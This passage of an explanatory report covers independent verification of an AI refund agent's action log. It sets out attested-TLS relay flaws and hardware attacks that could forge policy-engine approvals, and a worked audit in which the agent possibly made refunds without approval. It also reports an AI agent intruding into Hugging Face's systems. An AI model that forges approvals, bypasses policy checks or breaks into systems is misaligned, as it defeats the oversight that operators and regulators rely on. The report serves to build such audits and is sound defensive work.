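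Several vendors have accepted the results. Privasys, which makes attested connection software, switched to attestation after the handshake in September 2026. *Beyond the Identity Crisis*, by Oina and Miladinovic, describes a redesign at Cocos AI that ties the attestation report to the TLS session. Sardar and colleagues still consider Contrast and Meta's system vulnerable. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) identifies Meta's system as the Private Processing service for WhatsApp.

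Existing services may have an easier option. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to attest that the server's number in the key exchange, the 19 above, came from inside the protected machine. A tool holds back outgoing traffic until that check succeeds, and the application needs no changes. An attacker who sent 21 instead would fail the check, but one who could read the secret 15 from the machine's memory could still take over the connection.

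Sardar and colleagues go too far when they rank these flaws against hardware attacks, though the proofs don't depend on that ranking. They compare the Cocos flaw's severity score of 7.5 out of 10 with 5.9 for Fabricked, and conclude that attested TLS is among the weakest links. But the two scores are not directly comparable, because the 7.5 uses version 3.1 of the scoring system and AMD's 5.9 for Fabricked uses version 4.0. TEE.fail, another of the hardware attacks, has no score.

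The damage to the shop depends on what the sidecar accepts as a decision. If it accepts any answer that arrives over an attested connection, the attacker can answer "allow" to a refund of 900 euros, and the engine will have no record of it. If the sidecar requires the engine's signature on each decision, the attacker also needs the record-signing key. The attacker could instead send the engine a request for 180 euros and pass back the genuine "allow", but the hash of the arguments wouldn't match a request for 900. The attacker can still read every customer's request and block answers.

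The two keys are less separate than this suggests, because both are in the same machine's memory and an attacker who extracted one might well get the other. Running the sidecar and engine in a single attested machine removes the connection between them. A regulator who fetches the report from outside should rely on the record-signing key named in it, not on the connection.

### Countermeasures and what they miss

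A verifier can refuse machines with old firmware. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) lists the lowest firmware values that a report should show after the fix for Fabricked:

| AMD processor series | Lowest acceptable value |
|---|---|
| EPYC 7003 | 29, plus a separate mitigation flag |
| EPYC 8004 and 9004 | 28 |
| EPYC 9005 | 5 |

The verifier has to know which processor produced the report, because a firmware version number of 5 is fine on the newest of these chips and far too low on the others. Old firmware can't easily report a higher number, because on AMD's chips the key that signs the report depends partly on the firmware version.

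Requiring minimum versions rules out only the attacks the chip maker has fixed. AMD released the Fabricked fix for the 9005 series on 26 November 2025 but didn't publish its bulletin until 14 April 2026, so for more than four months a verifier had no public notice of what to require. The kettle refund would have a similar problem on an AMD machine. On 12 November 2026 the machine could have had the August firmware against Mior, but server makers weren't due to receive the platform update until December. When a flaw becomes public, an auditor also has to reconsider old records from machines that had it. The original timestamps don't help, because an attacker could have used the flaw at the time.

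Short-lived signing keys limit the damage from a theft like Skyfall's, but a thief who still controls the hypervisor can steal the next key too. Short-lived keys don't help against Mior or DDRop, because an attacker who can forge reports can forge a new report for each new key.

OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) lists no complete workaround for the relay flaw in Cocos AI. The partial measures it lists include updating firmware, checking every field of the attestation report, and having both sides present certificates from a recognised authority.

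Another approach is to prove who owns the machine. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes an endorsement from the organisation that owns it. If that organisation keeps strangers out of its data centres, physical attacks and the relays that depend on them become much less likely. But the endorsement is only as trustworthy as the organisation's guards and staff, and it gives no protection if the organisation itself is the attacker. The verifier also needs a reliable list of which processors belong to whom, and participants in the standards discussion have asked where it would get one.

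The shop could run one engine on an Intel machine and another on an AMD machine, and require both signatures. R-4 is deterministic, so engines that haven't been tampered with should agree. Mior and Skyfall would then affect only one of the two. However, both makers' chips are vulnerable to TEE.fail, so someone with physical access to a machine room that holds both servers would only have to carry out the attack twice. Using two machines works better if a different company houses each one. Even then, both engines would accept the same invented approver if the sidecar supplied one.

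Outside records, such as the payments ledger and an independent approvals server, don't depend on the processor. They limit what a forger can do undetected, but they can't replace the engine's record of its decision.

### Whether the hardware is worth having

Designers of decision records disagree about whether to rely on protected hardware. Tsyrulnikov's receipt format, the KNOX system and the Omega platform all use it. Farley and Chueayen publish formats for records that any server can produce. Figuera has the service that carried out the action provide the signature, so the operator's machine doesn't matter.

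The reason to use hardware is that without it, anyone with the shop's administrator password can probably copy the signing key and forge decisions. The published attacks on it require control of a hypervisor, and usually of the BIOS or the circuit board as well, which is much harder to get than a password.

The case for leaving attestation out is that ordinary signatures take little compute, work everywhere, and reveal changes made by anyone without the key. Readers are also less likely to trust them too much. Sardar and colleagues warn that successful attestation should count as only one input into governing an AI agent. They quote a spokesperson for Germany's federal information security office, who told The Register that confidential computing "alone cannot satisfy the requirements for digital sovereignty". For instance, it still depends on outside identity and key services.

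Figuera's choice is the strongest against a dishonest operator, because the operator never holds the signing key. It proves what the payments service received, often the most important thing to establish, but it can't prove that a policy engine ran. It also requires the services to cooperate.

Much of this dispute goes away once the attacker is specified:

| Whom the reader distrusts | What makes sense |
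|---|---|
| The agent, or an intruder who can reach only the stored logs | Ordinary signatures from an engine on a separate server, with outside checkpoints |
| The shop's administrators, when a cloud provider runs the hypervisor and guards the machine | Hardware attestation |
| The shop, when it owns the servers | Signatures or direct records from the payments service |
| The shop and its cloud provider together | Records from the payments service and an independent approvals server |

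Attestation is most useful in the second row. A shop that rents a virtual machine doesn't normally control the hypervisor or the BIOS and can't physically reach the server, so its administrators can't carry out any of the four hardware attacks without the provider's help. If the shop buys the same processor and installs it in its own back office, it has everything that Mior and DDRop require. The two machines could produce identical attestation reports, so a regulator who distrusts the shop should insist on proof of where the engine runs before giving the report much weight.

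## Carrying out an independent verification of an agent's action log

Suppose a regulator appoints an auditor in December 2026 to check the refunds that the shop's agent made in November. The auditor could err by trusting the shop too easily or by accusing it of a violation when a record is only missing. To avoid both errors, the auditor decides what would count as proof before reading any records.

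### Fixing the claim before opening the log

The shop's website says that "a policy engine approves every refund our agent makes". Nobody can check this claim as written because it doesn't give a policy version, dates or records. Zhao calls a claim auditable when it specifies four things: the policy and its version, the actions and period, the records and who writes each one, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The auditor must also be able to obtain the records. An auditor can tell without reading any logs that a claim such as "our agent is safe" fails this test.

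For the shop, the completed worksheet could look like this:

| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | R-4 with a limit of 200 euros, identified by the policy hash that begins 25d2 |
| Actions and period | Every refund the agent made through the shop's account with the payments company, 1–30 November 2026 |
| Records and writers | Decision log (the engine), request log (the sidecar), ledger (the payments company), approvals log (another company's approvals server), checkpoints (the witnesses) |
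| Decision rule | Each refund must carry the number of one "allow" decision, signed with an attested key, for the same order and amount. No other refund may use that number. Above 200 euros, the approvals log must also hold an approval for that order and amount |
| Out of reach | What the approver understood, and who is legally responsible |

The new claim is narrower than the one on the website. It covers only November and only one payments account.

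Zhao allows three verdicts:

- *Supported* means that the evidence captures every refund in scope and that each one meets the policy.
- *Contradicted* means that the records establish at least one violation. If the violation is that something is missing, such as a decision, the log that should contain it must be complete for the relevant period.
- *Undecidable* covers everything else, and the auditor has to name the missing record.

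A single bad refund is enough for a result of "contradicted", because Zhao leaves out materiality and sampling, the methods that professional auditors use to tolerate small errors. A shop that wants a tolerance should put it in the claim, for example by promising that "at least 99.5 per cent of refunds" follow the rule. It has to do so before the auditor sees the records, since otherwise it could choose a figure that it already knew it had met.

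### What to obtain, and from whom

The shop can supply anything that someone else's signature or hash protects, because the auditor would notice a change. Records that the shop could have edited or shortened should come directly from whoever wrote them, as should the values the auditor uses to judge the shop.

| Item | Best source | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reference values for the engine and its operating system | The auditor's own build, or the developers | The shop could supply values that match a modified engine |
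| Certificates, revocations and minimum firmware versions | The chip maker | An old list would hide a known flaw |
| Attestation reports | The shop | The hardware has signed them |
| Nonces used in those reports | The parties that chose them | Only they know when they chose them |
| Evidence of where the engine ran | The cloud provider | The report looks the same on a machine in the shop's back office |
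| The engine's public keys | The attestation reports | A forger can enclose a key of their own |
| Dates on which keys were revoked | An outside log | The shop could move a date |
| Decision records, stored requests and the text of R-4 | The shop | Signatures and hashes expose changes |
| Checkpoints | The witnesses | The shop could leave out an inconvenient one |
| Ledger, and a list of every login and key that could issue refunds | The payments company | The shop could edit a downloaded file |
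| Approvals log | The company that runs the approvals server | The shop could add an approval |

Configuration files can't replace these records. In Zhao's invented email case, the list of the agent's tools shows that it could email any address, but not which emails it sent in March. Likewise, a copy of R-4 shows what the engine should have allowed in November, but not what it actually allowed.

### The checks in order

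| Check | What a failure means | What the auditor does |
|---|---|---|
| Each attestation report has a valid signature, the right nonce, approved measurements and acceptable firmware, and debug mode is off | Some other program may have held the signing key | Treats decisions signed with that key as missing |
| A valid report covers each signing key, and each record reached an outside log before the key expired or was unsafe | A thief may have signed the record | Treats the record as missing |
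| Each record's signature matches its contents | Someone changed the record, or a database rewrote it in another format | Asks for the original bytes, and treats the record as missing if there are none |
| The decision numbers have no gaps, and the records lead to the witnesses' checkpoints | Records are missing, or someone rewrote the log | Marks that stretch of the log as incomplete |
| Running R-4 again on each stored request gives the recorded answer | The engine has a bug, or the shop supplied the wrong request or data | Counts a violation if R-4 forbade a refund that went out |
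| Every refund in the ledger meets the decision rule | A refund bypassed the engine, changed on the way or reused an approval | Counts a violation, or finds out which record is missing |
| Every "allow" has a refund in the ledger | The request never went out, or the ledger is incomplete | Asks the payments company, but counts no violation |

The order of the checks matters because the early ones determine which records the later ones can use. If the auditor started by comparing the log with the ledger, a forged approval might match a real refund and so appear genuine.

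A failure in the first four checks leaves the auditor with less evidence, but doesn't establish that anybody broke R-4. In Zhao's example, the firm lost an hour of its authorization server's log, and no surviving record contains the permission required for an email. Zhao points out that the permission may still have been given, and would report the lost log as a record-keeping fault, separately from the verdict on the email. Sokolov's two-part verdicts separate permission from attestation for a similar reason.

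The last row can point to gaps in the payments company's file, even though it finds no violations. Shaw's tests produced decisions that never reached the caller, so a few approvals without refunds are normal. But if 50 approvals from one afternoon had no refunds, the auditor should suspect that the file is missing that afternoon's records.

### When there are too many actions to read

In July 2026 an AI agent broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Security incident disclosure* (Hugging Face, 2026) explains that the company analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI. According to SecurityBrief UK, Hugging Face's analysis agents worked through a log of more than 17,000 events to rebuild the timeline.

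In an interview with Zorz (*Halo-record*, 2026), Brian Kuan, who wrote an open-source logging package for agents, said the agent took roughly 17,600 actions over five days. He added that, according to Hugging Face, reconstructing them by hand was impractical and only some of the agent's logs could be recovered. A person working through one action a minute would need about 293 hours, or 37 eight-hour days.

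At the same speed, a month of 1,204 refunds would take only 20 hours to check. But the support agent also looks up orders and writes to customers, so its complete log is much longer. The auditor should write the checks as a program, which can compare every hash and amount. A language model could help find odd entries but shouldn't decide the verdicts. In the Hearsay experiment, models that judged whether records were faithful also flagged many faithful ones.

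The auditor also needs to test the program. Zhao hasn't tested the method yet but describes a suitable test. The tester takes complete records with known violations, removes fields or whole records, and signs the shortened log again. The score counts correct verdicts, correct uses of "undecidable" and false accusations. An auditor could run this test on a copy of the shop's October records.

### The refunds of November 2026

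The payments company sends the auditor a ledger with 1,204 refunds for November. The shop's decision log has 1,201 approvals and 47 refusals. In the simplest case, the engine numbered these 1,248 decisions from 731 to 1,978 without a gap, and the witnesses hold checkpoints taken just before the first decision and just after the last.

The sidecar sends each decision number to the payments company as a payment reference, so the program can match the two records. It finds 1,201 pairs, of which 1,200 agree on the order and amount. That leaves four exceptions:

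| Order | Date | Ledger | Decision log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7731 | 12 November | 1,800 euros | Decision d-90412 allows 180 euros |
| 7732 | 12 November | 1,900 euros | No record |
| 7790 | 18 November | 60 euros | No record |
| 7815 | 26 November | 140 euros | No record |

Comparing the totals is a quick way to check the program. The approvals add up to 84,070 euros and the ledger to 87,790, a difference of 3,720. The three unrecorded refunds account for 2,100 euros of this, and the extra money on order 7731 for the other 1,620. Any unexplained remainder would mean the program had missed something.

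The verdict on each refund depends on whether the decision log is complete and whether staff can use the agent's refund account:

| Decision log | Refund account | Each of the three unrecorded refunds | The refund of 1,800 euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Agent only | Violation | Violation |
| Complete | Shared with staff | Undecidable | Violation |
| Incomplete | Agent only | Undecidable | Violation |
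| Incomplete | Shared with staff | Undecidable | Violation |

Given a complete log and an account that only the agent uses, the agent must have made the three refunds without the engine's approval. The refunds of 60 and 140 euros are violations too, even though R-4 would have allowed them, because the claim is that the engine approved every refund and neither was submitted to it for approval.

If staff share the account, an employee may have made the three refunds, which would put them outside the claim. The auditor can ask the payments company which login or device was used for each one. If the log is incomplete, the missing part may contain the approvals. If both are true, the auditor has to establish who made the refunds and whether they were approved before counting a violation.

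The refund of 1,800 euros is a violation in every row because the decision rule checks each refund against the decision whose number it carries. This refund carries the number d-90412, and the signed decision with that number allows 180 euros, so no lost record can change the verdict. If the rule required only that some decision cover each refund, the verdict with an incomplete log would be "undecidable", because a lost decision might have approved 1,800 euros.

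The shared account doesn't help the shop here either. The sidecar logged paying a refund under d-90412, and the ledger has only one refund with that number. An employee could have made that refund only if the sidecar had logged a payment it never sent. An auditor who suspects this should again ask the payments company which login made the refund.

### When only part of the log is missing

Even with an incomplete log, a verifier can sometimes tell that an unrecorded refund was a violation. Suppose only the agent uses the account, and the decision numbers jump from 1,452 to 1,459 on the morning of 18 November. Six decisions are missing, and one of them may have approved the 60-euro refund made that morning. If each decision expires after a minute, none of the six can have covered the refunds of 12 and 26 November, so those two are violations. Checkpoints from before and after the gap can confirm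 its date, which is safer than relying on the engine's clock.

When engine records are missing, another record can also show whether an action broke a rule. The refund of 1,900 euros on order 7732 needed an approver. If the approvals log is complete and has no approval for that order, the refund broke the rule, whatever the missing records contain.

### The verdict on the month

The refund on order 7731 is enough to make the November claim "contradicted" in all four situations. Without that refund, the claim would be "contradicted" only if the log were complete and only the agent used the account. Otherwise it would be "undecidable". The claim could be "supported" only if every refund passed and the payments company confirmed that its ledger included every refund.

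A tolerance could change the result. The 1,200 good refunds are 99.7 per cent of the total, so a promise that "at least 99.5 per cent of refunds" follow the rule would hold. But the four exceptions add up to 3,900 euros, or 4.4 per cent of the money refunded. The same promise about the money would fail, even if the 1,800 euros were the only proven violation.

A dishonest shop also has a reason to lose records, since a verdict of "undecidable" sounds better than "contradicted". Zhao leaves open who should bear the uncertainty when the records are inconclusive. A contract can settle this by requiring the shop to repay any refund it can't account for, without treating the missing record as proof of a violation.

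### What makes a verifier independent

An auditor whom the shop chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient, so the regulator or an important customer should appoint the auditor. Zhao advises companies that buy AI agents to ask whether an auditor they appoint can obtain the records. Kuan compares the alternative to a vendor handing over its own logs and asking for trust, and points out that SOC 2, a common type of security audit, requires an independent accredited auditor. He has a commercial interest because he plans to fund his package with a paid witness service, but the comparison is fair.

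The auditor also shouldn't have produced the evidence. In their draft architecture for auditing agents, Kuehlewind and Birkholz make the auditor a separate role that can belong to a different organisation from the agent, the recorder and the transparency log. They allow one organisation to take several roles, but warn that a recorder run by the agent's host could collude with it. A firm that had been the shop's only witness would be a poor choice of auditor because it would be checking its own countersignatures.

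How the auditor gets the data matters as much as how the auditor is appointed. In Zhao's email case, the three logs come from the agent, the identity team's authorization server and the IT department's mail gateway. Zhao treats the last two as independent because other teams run them, which makes sense for an internal audit. But all three teams belong to the same firm, so a regulator who distrusts the firm should treat the logs as records from a single party.

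If the auditor publishes the program and hashes of its inputs, anyone with access to the same records can repeat the signature checks and the matching, so these steps require less trust in the auditor. Kuan's package goes further and lets anyone check a log's hash chain without a key or an account. A biased auditor could do the most harm when judging whether a log is complete or who was using a shared account, because nobody can automate those judgments.

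#### What the auditor may see

The auditor needs little private information to check the refunds. The decision number, order, amount, time and any approver are enough to run R-4 and compare the result with the ledger, so the auditor doesn't need the customer's name or the conversation about the kettle set. The auditor can start with those five fields for all 1,204 refunds and ask for more only about the four exceptions. A code can replace the approver's name as long as the approvals server uses the same code.

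In their draft, Kuehlewind and Birkholz suggest similar limits. A public log would hold only a hash of a conversation, and the conversation itself would stay in controlled storage. If a record must contain private content, its writer should be able to encrypt it for a specific auditor. An entry would still reveal that something happened at a certain time. An identifier that links records across several companies could also let those companies follow a user's activity, so Kuehlewind and Birkholz suggest using a different identifier with each service unless someone needs to link the records.

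Automatic redaction is less reliable. Kuan's package hashes the original values and keeps a summary, using common patterns to find and remove secrets and personal data from the summary. The pattern matching might miss an address that a customer writes in an unusual way.

### Logs shared between organisations

The shop and the payments company are only two organisations, but an agent may also pass work to other companies' agents, and then no single log covers the whole job. Kuehlewind and Birkholz describe a user who asks an agent to book a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent. The user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled, and any of the three agents could be at fault.

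In the draft, each party writes its own records. They share a trace identifier, and each one refers to the event before it, so an auditor can put them in order. For the flight, the records might read as follows (the entries are invented):

| Request | Sender's record | Receiver's record |
|---|---|---|
| User to own agent | Cheap fare | Cheap fare |
| Own agent to agency's agent | Economy, under 150 euros | Economy, under 150 euros |
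| Agency's agent to airline's agent | Business class | Business class |

The agency's agent received a request for economy and asked for business class, so the agency made the error. If the airline's record instead showed "economy", the two records of the last request would conflict. The auditor would need the agency's signature on the original message to know which record was correct.

The parties also have to record who gave whom permission to act, and nobody may remove or reorder the earlier names in that chain. Another type of record covers each change in permissions. By reading these change records in order, the auditor can work out what an agent was allowed to do at any moment.

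Each company can keep its own store of records and send copies to the company it is dealing with, over their existing connection. Kuehlewind and Birkholz warn that this requires more trust in each company than an outside store would. The copies still help, because a company that later edits its own record can't change the copy its partner received.

An auditor may find it harder to obtain the records than to read them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, distinguishes agents that one organisation governs from those that several organisations run under agreed rules. In the second arrangement, no single organisation can control the whole system. An auditor appointed by the shop's regulator may have no power over a warehouse company in another country. Before the companies connect their agents, they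 therefore need to agree on who may inspect the records, how long each company keeps them and which identifiers they share. Such an agreement may be impossible in open networks with no common authority. Kuehlewind and Birkholz concede that their design can't deal with a service that refuses to record what happened, or with collusion among all the parties.

### What laws and standards require in December 2026

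According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to keep logs that help identify risks and substantial changes, support monitoring after a product goes on sale, and let the organisations that use a system monitor its operation. These passages don't mention a second writer for the logs or require attestation.

The duty doesn't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), or Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed it to these dates:

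| Type of high-risk system | Start date |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Products covered by the laws in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and users of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed. The support agent probably isn't a high-risk system, since it only refunds purchases. Other rules may matter more to the shop. Kuehlewind and Birkholz cite the EU's payment services directive as an example of rules that require transactions to be attributable, authorised and auditable.

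Two technical standards on AI logging were still pending in September 2026. The international standard ISO/IEC 24970 was a final draft, and the European prEN 18229-1 was awaiting approval. Zhao couldn't obtain either text, and so couldn't use them to tell the shop who must write its records.

The IETF is developing a framework for the identity and permissions of AI agents, called draft-ietf-wimse-aims. It replaced an earlier draft by Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, after one of the organisation's working groups adopted that draft. In the July version, Kasselman and colleagues require tamper-evident audit records with at least these details:

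- the agent's authenticated identity
- the user or system it acted for, if any
- the resource or tool
- the requested action and the decision
- the time and an identifier that links related records
- any security assessment that influenced the decision
- any later withdrawal of permission or other remedy, and its cause

The list doesn't include the amount of a refund. Zhao finds the same gap in the September version, which requires the action but not the arguments that determine its effect. A log that met only the minimum could show that the engine allowed a refund on order 7731 without showing that it allowed 180 euros, and the auditor would have nothing to compare with the 1,800 in the ledger.

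The July draft doesn't name a second writer. It mentions evidence from protected hardware as one way to assess an agent before giving it credentials, but requires no particular method. It is stricter about human approval, because a click in the agent's own interface doesn't count as authorization unless an authorization server has issued a matching permission. That would help with a 900-euro refund if the permission named the order and amount. However, another IETF draft points out that the framework doesn't define a signed record of the decision and leaves the format to implementers.

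AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents, now requires tamper-evident logging while the agent runs, according to Kuan. That requirement alone wouldn't expose the three unrecorded refunds.

Zhao wants standards to require both a second writer and approvals tied to exact arguments. Until they do, the shop's contract with the payments company has to provide for both. The contract should also require the decision number and amount in every ledger entry. The regulator should ask for these terms before the agent makes its first refund, because the payments company can't add a decision number to November's ledger if nobody sent one.
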